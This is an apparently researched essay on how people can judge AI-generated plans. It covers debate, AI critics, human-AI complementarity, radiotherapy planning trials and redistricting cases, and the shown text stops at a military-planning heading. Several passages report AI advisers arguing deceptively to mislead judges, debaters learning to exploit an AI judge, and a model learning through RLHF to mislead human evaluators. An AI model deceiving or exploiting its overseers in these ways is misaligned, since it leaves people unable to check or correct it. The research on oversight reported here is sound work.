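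In a second game, a beginner with one honest and two deceptive advisers lost after capturing a piece, a move the honest adviser had called a terrible blunder. He was short of time and hadn't fully learned chess notation, so he struggled to follow even good advice.

We can learn almost nothing from one win in two games about how often advised players win. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The organisers also couldn't find an opponent that would reliably beat the first player when he played without advice, so he might have won anyway. Human advisers with a modest advantage are a weak substitute for an AI system far better than the reviewer.

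*AI debate*, an online exercise by Richard Willis, asked readers to choose between chess moves recommended by two imaginary AI systems, one truthful and one deceptive. Willis wrote the arguments for both. In the first position, three of the five readers who answered sided with the deceptive system, including the strongest player among them. The two moves were close in strength, though, and Willis later said he should have picked a clearer case.

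In the second position, readers could ask questions. One reader questioned both systems at length and chose the deceptive system's move with 75% confidence. The move turned a clearly better position into a clearly worse one. He had checked several lines of play, but he accepted the deceptive system's claim about the one reply that refuted the move and never asked the other system about that reply.

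Willis thought that asking the truthful system about that reply would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader might still have believed the wrong side. The director could make the same mistake if she asked each system only about its own plan. She should also ask each system about its rival's most important claims, starting with any claim that rules out an obvious objection. The experiment had only a handful of readers, too few to show how often this would help.

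### When the better arguer wins

A judge might side with whichever adviser argues better, even if that adviser is wrong. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose advisers have skill ratings like those of chess players, so that a 200-point advantage means winning about 76% of the time, and suppose that defending the truth adds a 200-point bonus. An honest adviser then wins about 76% of debates against an equally skilled dishonest one, half if the dishonest one's rating is 200 points higher before the bonus, and only about 24% if it is 400 points higher.

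Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy. One method was to generate several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. The same model argued both sides with the same help, so the debaters differed only in which answer they had to defend. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, more skilled debaters also made debate more accurate, while more skilled advisers made consultancy less accurate. Persuasive skill seems more likely to mislead judges when nobody of similar skill can reply.

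In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results compare AI systems with people, so they don't show what happens when two equally persuasive systems argue before the same judge. They do show the risk of asking an engineer to argue against an AI system, since the engineer may know more about the hospital and still lose.

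Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both used two copies of one model as advisers. This gives the advisers equal general ability but doesn't ensure that they defend their positions equally well. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that models argue more effectively for what they already believe. If the model wrongly believes that the weekend move is safer, the copy defending that move has an advantage, and the other copy may overlook the best case against it.

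Training debaters could make persuasion a bigger problem. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. Most debaters in experiments with human judges were not trained against such judges over many rounds. Debaters with that training may produce worse results.

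### From two given answers to two plans

Some of these findings should carry over, because people probably read evidence and respond to one-sided advice in much the same way when the options are plans. Quotations and other evidence a judge can look up seem to help more reliably than argument alone, so advisers could attach the test result or contract clause behind each important claim. The director also has good reason to be wary of a single persuasive adviser.

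The accuracy figures don't carry over to comparing plans, because in most of the experiments with people exactly one of two answers was right. An adviser can settle what a character did by quoting the story, but it has no such text to prove whether nurses will cope with six weeks of double entry.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs of plans, both are worse than keeping the old system. If the director must name a winner in every debate, she approves 20 bad plans however well she judges. If she picks the better plan in 80% of the other 80 pairs, she picks the worse one 16 times. Raising her accuracy to 90% cuts those 16 mistakes to eight, but she still approves the 20 bad plans. A third adviser could argue for keeping the old system, so that she could at least consider it.

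The May study is closer to an approval decision because its judges could reject the one solution they saw. But the judges were AI models, and a program or the puzzle's hidden answer could show whether that solution was right. The chess exercises had options of varying quality, but too few players to measure anything.

Parrish and colleagues let their judges abstain, which resembles asking for more time before approving either plan. With a larger reward for abstaining when unsure, judges who had read the first arguments gave fewer wrong answers (13.3% instead of 20.4%) but also fewer right ones (60.6% instead of 72.8%). The director could also reduce her mistakes by asking for more time when unsure, but she would delay some plans that she would have been right to approve.

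## Experiments with AI critiques and critiques of critiques

An AI critic can tell the director what is wrong with the weekend move without offering her another plan. Suppose it reports that nobody has tested returning to the old records. She can ask the engineers for the test results, and if there are none, she knows the plan has a serious gap. But she still doesn't know whether the staged move has a worse one, or whether any plan could avoid it. An alternative can show her that a better plan is available without showing what is wrong with the proposal.

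Whether a critique or a rival solution is easier to check depends on the kind of fault. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic puzzle in which a solution has to satisfy every condition on a long list. A critique names one condition that the solution breaks, so the reader has to check only that condition, whereas checking a rival solution means going through the whole list. Similarly, the director's engineers could confirm in a minute that jobs 212 and 3,040 need the same server at noon, but they could not confirm as quickly that a new schedule of 4,000 jobs has no such clash.

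An alternative is easier to check than a critique when the proposal works but isn't the best plan available. In the flight-planning experiment, a critic could have objected to the headwinds on the southern route, but the pilot would still have needed to see a northern route that arrived eight minutes earlier to know that he could avoid them without losing time.

### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of stories and articles. Some participants also saw up to eight critiques by a language model, which they could copy or edit. They listed about 50% more flaws than the others and took only slightly longer.

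To check that people weren't just copying bad criticisms to make a longer list, the researchers had some of the summary writers plant a subtle flaw and describe it separately. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they saw the AI critiques, which is still less than half. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

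The experiment measured how many flaws people found, not whether they would have chosen the better of two summaries. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They also found signs that a model may recognise a poor answer without being able to say what is wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly narrow as models grew. A critic that lists few objections may therefore still rate the plan as probably flawed, so the director should ask for that rating as well as the list.

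Two years later, OpenAI tried the idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, rather than inserted bugs, contractors preferred the AI's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

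CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more invented ones and more trivial complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. In this experiment, people were more useful for filtering CriticGPT's objections than for finding bugs it had missed.

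The contractors who rated the critiques could see a description of the known bug, but the director would have no such description. If a critic sends her ten objections, four of them invented, and an engineer needs two hours to investigate each, the invented objections take up a full working day. She might also reject a good plan because of an objection that nobody had time to investigate.

Reviews of scientific papers resemble reviews of plans more closely, because no answer key exists. The conference AAAI tried AI reviews alongside human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports survey results. Among the people running the review process, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. For *On the limits and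 opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of them thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, while the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience. These are opinions about the critiques and don't show whether editors made better decisions with them. Still, they suggest that the director should ask an experienced engineer to read the plan even after an AI has critiqued it.

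### Working with an unreliable assistant

Finding flaws is only part of judging an answer. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people used an AI assistant however they liked and then had to give a final answer.

| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
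| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The results leave out one of the five participants on each task. Those two had scored 84% and 89% working alone, better than the model, so they didn't fit a test of people who need its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which the director wouldn't, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked.

Participants developed sensible habits, such as asking the assistant for specific facts before asking for its answer, and some restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. But their confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, and when the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

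*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) later reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in the rest, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

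A rough calculation supports their explanation. If people who score 57.2% on four-choice questions either know the answer or guess, they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those too, they will score about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. People could therefore have done this well without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories, where participants could search the text for quotations.

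They then ran an experiment that gave people more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

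The guided group got 73% right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting all of them. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggested lines of research would help a non-expert find the right answer.

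On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Like a generator's failure to find a better plan, this is weak evidence when the search is poor. Suppose 75% of the answers are right and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong one only 20% of the time. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence from 75% to about 79%. The research still helped somewhat, since participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. But if the director has already read the AI's recommendation, she should look for facts that would show it is wrong, and ask how likely she would have been to find them.

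### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can help with research without giving its own conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind. People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict.

The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote among people was right for 71.3% and the AI for only 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

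The researchers then gave separate groups of people nine forms of AI help and compared them with an unaided group. On the 280 difficult sentences, only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict, which they were not shown, was correct, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. They did no worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong.

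People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments together didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either.

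The results for showing only evidence are promising but inconclusive. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but even if none of the nine forms of help worked, chance would produce at least one result that strong up to a fifth of the time. A follow-up with more raters increased overall accuracy to 91.3%, but the researchers compared it with votes collected earlier, when the raters had less practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved enough that the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate.

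For the weekend move, this kind of help would give the director the supplier's contract terms and the rehearsal logs, without a statement that the plan is safe. She may need less of this help as she gains experience with such plans, so the hospital should keep testing whether it still improves her decisions.

### Showing people several candidate answers

Two studies from 2026 tested something closer to an alternative plan. In one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, to questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

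In the same study, Xu and colleagues split questions into parts and asked people to answer the parts the model was unsure of. This added 25 points on questions about long stories but nothing on the three tests of detecting deception. They think the method failed on those tests because the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

The larger study is less encouraging. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions related to AI safety. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from just following the model's first choice.

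They compared majority votes from groups of three raters. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidates. But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that the model got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right.

When the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of emotional understanding in conversations. Picking at random from three candidates would have done better. People couldn't see which candidate the model preferred, so its first choice probably also seemed the most plausible to them or had the most convincing rationale.

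One of the eight sets asked people whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% when they saw the candidate answers, while their accuracy on safe plans improved. This pattern resembles the lower threshold for saying yes that Benk and Miller measured.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the help caused these changes. The candidates were also answers to one question rather than plans for one goal, and all came from a single model. A second generator or a plan from an engineer might be more useful. But the result is good reason not to assume that the director will recognise a better plan when she sees it.

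### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is hard to judge, another critic could review it. Wen and colleagues proposed that judging critiques is easier than writing them, and that the task gets easier with each further level of critique. They tested this with 32 graduates on five kinds of examination, each with 64 multiple-choice questions.

At the first level, a person answers a question and explains the answer. At the second, another person reads two such answers, writes a critique comparing them, and gives their own answer. At the third, another person reads two of those critiques along with the original answers, then answers the question. The table gives the accuracy at each level and the average time for that step in minutes.

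| | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4) | 58.1% (17.0) | 60.9% (15.8) | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6) | 82.5% (14.6) | 90.6% (15.5) | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8) | 78.7% (13.9) | 84.4% (10.3) | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7) | 75.0% (16.0) | 79.7% (15.0) | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3) | 84.4% (15.5) | 85.9% (12.6) | 84.9% |

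Accuracy rose at every level, and the last step was also the quickest in four of the five examinations. However, that step relied on two earlier answers and two earlier critiques. In Chinese reading, the final judgement took ten minutes, but the whole process took about 74 minutes of people's time.

The last column shows the result of a simple vote that took similar effort. Wen and colleagues counted a critique of critiques as five units of work and compared it with a vote among five answers or three critiques, and the table shows whichever vote did better. The critique of critiques beat the better vote by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or less than one question out of 64. The advantage was largest in mathematics, at about two or three questions. Most of the improvement over a single answer could therefore have come from having more people work on the question.

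People were 3 to 9 points more accurate than a vote among the two answers and two critiques they read, so they added something of their own. The researchers also tried a further level of critique on two exams. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes that took equal effort.

In the second set of experiments, AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged them. The examinations were harder, and the models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, from 2024. The table compares how often people were right with how often the model's own answers were right.

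| | Model's answers | People answering alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

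People who couldn't match the model on their own did better than it after reading two of its answers. This supports the claim that judging is easier than answering. The evidence for adding levels of critique is much weaker. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four settings and at the second-to-last level in the fourth.

The researchers had also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, its two answers often differed, so the reader knew that at least one was wrong. When a model makes the same mistake every time, the reader gets no such warning. The director would be in that position if both AI plans relied on the broken export function.

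When models critiqued their own answers, and then their own critiques, they mostly failed to improve on the original answers. For example, when the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 read one right and one wrong answer, its critiques reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. Its critiques of those critiques did so 55.7% of the time, and the next level 52.3%. When both answers were wrong, its critiques were right only 1.1% of the time. These models are small and old, and current ones may do much better, but adding levels of critique can't help if every critic misses the same mistake.

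With a fixed budget, the director may do about as well by asking several managers to criticise the plan separately and taking a vote. Voting is also easier to organise than a chain in which each person waits for the previous one to finish.

### When the system learns what convinces people

The systems in these experiments generally didn't learn from the people judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies a model that was rewarded for answers people were likely to approve. On reading questions and programming tasks, the model learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong.

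The researchers also trained a model only to be correct, using an answer key for the reading questions and automatic tests for the programs. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators said they were unsure. A rise in approval is therefore poor evidence that a generator's plans have improved.

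Training on people's ratings could distort critics in the same way. CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques, but the contractors knew about the planted bugs and could see whether a critique had found them. If the hospital trained a critic on which objections its managers found helpful, the managers would have no known faults to check the objections against, and the critic could learn to raise objections they like to hear. Planting a few faults in old plans would give them that check.

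A more capable system may be harder to oversee even without this training. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and found that the overseer succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew. The overseers were AI models, so the results don't show how capable a generator has to be before a hospital director can no longer check its plans. Her abilities are also more uneven than a single rating would suggest, since she may be unable to follow the database work but still know better than any model which wards can't spare a nurse on Friday night.

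## Field evidence from medicine, courts, military planning and software agents

Oncologists, judges, military officers and programmers already review machine-made plans as part of their work. The table shows how their situations differ.

| | What makes the plans | Who judges them | Standard | Whether anyone learns if the judgement was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | A machine-learning model and human planners | The treating oncologist | Dose to the tumour and to healthy organs | Partly: other experts can rate both plans, but the patient receives only one |
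| District maps | A legislature draws the contested map, and software draws others | Judges | The law and the state's own mapping rules | No later event settles it |
| Military planning | Software and human teams | Commanders and their staff | Whether the plan could work | In exercises, if someone scores the choice |
| Software agents | A language model | The user | What the user wanted | Sometimes, when the result visibly fails |

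### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in treatment

Before a patient has radiotherapy, a specialist plans the beams so that the tumour gets the prescribed dose and nearby organs get as little as possible. An oncologist then approves the plan. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested how oncologists choose between a specialist's plan and a machine's. This is the closest field test of checking a plan against a machine-generated alternative.

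*Clinicians hesitant to use AI* (Fischer, 2021) describes a test of a machine-learning model that had learned from the treatment plans of 99 earlier patients. For each new case, the model made one plan and a radiation therapist made another in the usual way. An oncologist, who didn't know who or what had made each plan, judged whether each was acceptable and picked one. In the simulation phase, the 50 patients had already been treated, so the choice didn't affect their treatment. In the second phase, another 50 patients were about to start treatment and would receive the plan the oncologist picked.

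| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist chose the machine's plan | 83% | 61% |
| Oncologist rated the machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Oncologist chose the machine's plan when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

The first two rows come from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* and the third from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which covers a conference talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports a p-value of 0.02 for the fall from 83% to 61%. If each phase counts as 50 independent choices, the true fall could be from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

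Judged by expert review and dose measurements, the machine's plans were better in about 80% of cases in both phases, so they had not become worse. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in how the treating physicians perceived the machine's plans and how much they liked them. Fischer attributes the change to fear of poorly validated AI systems, but the study didn't establish that. Hospital Healthcare Europe notes that the researchers couldn't fully account for the difference.

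If the human plan was better in the 20% of cases where the machine's was not, the percentages imply that oncologists chose the machine's plan in about 47% of those cases in simulation but only 21% in real treatment. They had become less willing to choose the machine's plans, whether those plans were better or worse, and their ability to tell good from bad hardly changed. Benk and Miller measured a similar shift in threshold in their word puzzles, but in the opposite direction. Because the machine's plan was usually better, the extra caution led oncologists to choose the better plan less often, about 73% of the time in treatment compared with 84% in simulation. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded figures and on only about ten cases per phase in which the human plan was better.

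It is odd that oncologists came to favour the machine's plans less when nobody had told them which plans those were. They may have recognised the machine's style, or thought they did. Berlin's talk described cases in which the oncologist chose the machine's plan, which was the better one, but believed a person had made it. Or people treating a real patient may prefer plans that look like the ones they normally approve, whoever made them. The phases also involved different patients and different numbers of oncologists (seven in the first, nine in the second), so some of the fall may reflect who took part.

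The reluctance may also have faded. UroToday reports that oncologists at the centre later used machine-made plans for about 80% of more than 100 further patients. The report doesn't compare those choices with an independent rating, so it is unclear whether the oncologists had become better judges or had grown used to the machine.

Each patient receives only one plan, so their health afterwards can't show which plan was better for them. Expert ratings of both plans are the best standard available, but they are still judgements.

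### Later radiotherapy trials

A smaller study at Groningen in the Netherlands also found a drop. *A blinded clinical study* (van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared machine and human plans for proton therapy, a kind of radiotherapy, in patients with throat cancer. A team that didn't know which plans were the machine's preferred them in all ten retrospective cases but in only five of eight prospective ones. With so few patients, an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07.

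*A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial at the Toronto centre, involving 61 patients with brain tumours. Each oncologist saw one machine plan and one or two human plans, without labels. Machine plans made up 34.5% of those shown and 36.1% of those chosen, so oncologists neither favoured nor avoided them. They rated over 90% of each kind acceptable. The machine plans delivered about 1 Gy less radiation to the normal brain on average, but Tsang and colleagues couldn't tell whether that would matter to patients.

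The trial had no simulation phase, so it doesn't show whether real stakes changed anyone's choices. Before revealing the labels, the researchers tested the blinding by asking the oncologists to guess which plan was the machine's. About half of the guesses were right, compared with the 34.5% expected by chance (p = 0.084). Oncologists may sometimes recognise a machine's plan, which makes the first explanation of the Toronto result a little more plausible.

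*Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026) presents a debate between two medical physicists about how much people should intervene in automated planning. Joseph Harms, who wants systems designed to work with planners, notes that several prospective studies found less preference for AI-made plans once they reached the clinic. Carlos Cardenas, who wants to minimize routine intervention, cites a study by Hansen and colleagues in which physicians comparing unlabelled plans chose the automated one for 29 of 30 patients with head and neck cancer. Preference for automated plans therefore doesn't always fall in clinical use. Hansen's automated plans also reduced the dose to healthy organs by up to 6.5 Gy, an advantage that is easier to see than a small one.

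Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists compared the same 16 pairs of plans and gave the same verdict on 11. For tumours near the edge of the lung, one preferred the machine's plan in 62.5% of cases and the other in 37.5%. Cardenas cites a study in which three physicians reviewed plans and flagged organs they thought got too much radiation. Of the flagged organs, 83% were flagged by only one physician. When experts differ this much, one person's choice between two acceptable plans is weak evidence about which is better.

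### What happens after the trial ends

A trial produces two plans per patient, but a clinic that adopts automated planning to save time will usually stop making the second one. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Groningen clinic checked its machine plans for 78 patients over 28 months. A planner spent about two hours adjusting each plan, and a separate program estimated how low the dose to each organ could reasonably go. An oncologist, a planner and a physicist then went through the scan slice by slice. For every fifth patient, a planner also made a complete plan by hand, and the clinic compared the two plans without labels.

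In the 16 comparisons, the adjusted machine plans gave the parotid glands, which produce saliva, about 1.1 Gy less radiation on average than the manual plans. The machine plans met every clinical goal for 14 of the 16 patients, while the manual plans did so for all 16. The review team accepted all 78 adjusted machine plans. That may mean every plan was good, but a team that approved plans regardless of quality would have the same record. The comparisons are more informative than the approval record because they could have shown that the manual plan was clearly better.

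If one machine plan in 20 were seriously worse than a manual one, 16 comparisons would still have a 44% chance of missing the problem. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest making a manual plan for only every tenth patient as trust grows. With eight comparisons, the chance of missing the problem would rise to 66%.

Many hospitals have nobody to make a comparison plan. The ARCHERY trial tested automated planning with more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the software planned to a high standard for over 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases, though the results have not yet been published in a journal. Someone still has to notice the prostate plans that fall short, about one in seven. Hospitals that lack specialists would gain most from the software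 but would also find it hardest to spot these plans.

### District maps in court

American courts have considered more machine-generated alternatives than any oncologist has. State legislatures redraw their congressional districts after each census, and opponents sometimes sue, claiming that a new map unfairly favours one party or dilutes the votes of a racial group. The contested map is the proposal, and experts use software to draw thousands of alternatives for the same state, known as an ensemble. The ensemble shows what maps usually look like when they follow a given set of rules, and the judge doesn't choose a replacement from it.

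One common way to generate an ensemble is recombination, which DeFord, Duchin and Solomon described in 2021:

1. The program starts with a valid map, in which each district is a connected group of voting precincts.
2. It picks two neighbouring districts at random and merges them.
3. It links all the precincts in the merged area into a random network with no loops.
4. It cuts one link so that the network falls into two parts with nearly equal populations. These become the new districts.
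5. It checks the new map against any other rules, such as a limit on how many counties a map may split, and then repeats the process from the second step.

After many repetitions, the maps look little like the first one. The expert uses precinct-level votes from past elections to count how many seats each party would have won on each map. The contested map is an outlier if it gives one party more seats than 99% of these maps do.

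An outlier is unlikely to have come from the program's rules alone, but the comparison doesn't show what else influenced it. If the legislature wanted to keep sitting members in their own districts and the expert left that goal out of the program, an innocent map could look extreme. The result also depends on the program sampling fairly from the maps that follow the rules. Even a fair sample can't show how extreme a map has to be before it is illegal.

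### *Rucho*: how far from typical is too far

The Supreme Court divided over that last point in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). North Carolina's Republican legislators had openly drawn a map to win ten of the state's 13 congressional seats, and Republicans won ten in 2016. One expert generated 3,000 maps using the state's own criteria, except partisan advantage. Democrats would have won at least one more seat under all of these maps, and three or four more under 77% of them. A second expert generated 24,518 maps using more general criteria, and Democrats would have won at least one more seat under over 99% of them.

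The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal courts can't decide claims that a map favours one party too much. Chief Justice Roberts objected to using the counts as a constitutional standard, though he didn't dispute the counts themselves. He argued that if the baseline comes from each state's own mapping criteria, then what the Constitution allows depends on rules chosen by the people accused of gerrymandering, and different criteria would produce a different typical map. He also saw no principled way to decide how far from typical a map could be before it was unconstitutional.

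Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the state's own criteria were the right baseline because judges then wouldn't have to decide for themselves what a fair map looks like. They would ask only how far partisanship had moved the map from what the state's other aims would have produced. She thought courts could strike down the worst maps without an exact cut-off, as they do in other areas of law.

Both opinions took the ensemble seriously as a description of the map. They disagreed about the standard, and 30,000 more maps wouldn't have resolved that. The hospital's director faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If her software shows that the weekend move keeps wards on paper records for longer than 95% of feasible plans do, she still has to decide whether that matters more than six weeks of double entry.

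*Rucho* did not affect claims under state constitutions. In 2018, Pennsylvania's supreme court had relied partly on simulated maps when it struck down the state's congressional map.

### *Milligan*: a state relies on simulated maps

In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the state relied on simulations. About a quarter of Alabama's people are Black, but only one of its seven districts had a Black majority. The plaintiffs sued under the Voting Rights Act and submitted 11 example maps, each with two such districts. Alabama argued that courts should compare its map with maps drawn by computer without regard to race, which rarely or never contained two majority-Black districts.

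The Court rejected that argument, five to four. It found that the simulations Alabama cited left out some of the state's own mapping criteria, and that one large set used outdated census figures. It also declined to make judges decide "a contest of computers", because it saw no reliable way for them to choose between rival programs.

The Court added that two million maps are very few when Alabama has at least trillions of trillions of possible ones. On its own, this is a weak objection. A poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a city. With 10,000 independently drawn maps, an expert can estimate how common a feature is to within about 0.2 percentage points if it appears in 1% of all qualifying maps, however many of those exist. Recombination produces maps that each resemble the one before, so they aren't independent, and an expert needs many more than 10,000 of them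 to get that precision.

The missing criteria are a more serious problem. Two programs that weigh county boundaries differently may sample from different sets of maps, and if a program samples from the wrong set, more sampling only measures that set more precisely. A judge who can't read the code has to rely on each side's expert to say which criteria the program used. The director is in a similar position when a generator reports that it searched 50 plans and found nothing better than the weekend move.

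### *Alexander* and *Callais*: one map that meets the state's aims

A single alternative became decisive in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). South Carolina had moved many Black voters out of a district around Charleston. The plaintiffs said the legislature had sorted voters by race, which is usually unconstitutional. The state said it had sorted them by party to keep the seat Republican, which federal courts allow after *Rucho*. Because most Black voters there support Democrats, either motive would produce nearly the same map.

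The Court sided with the state, six to three. It held that plaintiffs in such cases should normally produce an alternative map that achieves the state's political goal with a better racial balance, and that courts should count it against them if they don't. The simulated maps in the case were not designed to keep the district safely Republican, so they could show that the state's map was unusual but not whether race or party was the reason.

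The majority reasoned that software makes such a map easy to draw, so plaintiffs who don't offer one probably couldn't draw one. Dawid and colleagues analysed this inference, and the missing map is evidence only if the plaintiffs would have looked for one and shown it. Justice Kagan pointed out in dissent that the Court had ruled in 2017 that plaintiffs didn't need an alternative map, so these plaintiffs had little reason to prepare one. In later cases a missing map will be stronger evidence, because both sides will know about the requirement.

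*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) extends this approach to the Voting Rights Act. The Court struck down a Louisiana map that included a second majority-Black district, and tightened the test for claims like the one in *Milligan*. Plaintiffs must now draw their example maps without using race as a criterion. The maps must also serve the state's lawful aims, including political ones, as well as the contested map does.

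If a plaintiff's map does everything the state says it wanted and also gives Black voters a better chance, the state's stated aims can't explain the difference. But the state now has a great deal of control over the comparison, because every aim it lists rules out more alternatives. If one map in ten satisfies each aim, independently of the others, then only one in 10,000 satisfies four aims, and one in 100,000 satisfies five. A court would have to check that the legislature held those aims when it drew the map and didn't add them after the lawsuit began.

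No later event shows whether a court judged a map correctly. An election shows who won under the map, but not whether the legislature drew it based on race or party, or how much partisanship is too much. Judges have time, opposing experts and a duty to give reasons, which oncologists and programmers usually lack. With these advantages, courts found flaws in particular ensembles of computer-generated maps, but they didn't reach agreement on what the ensembles meant.

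### Military courses of action

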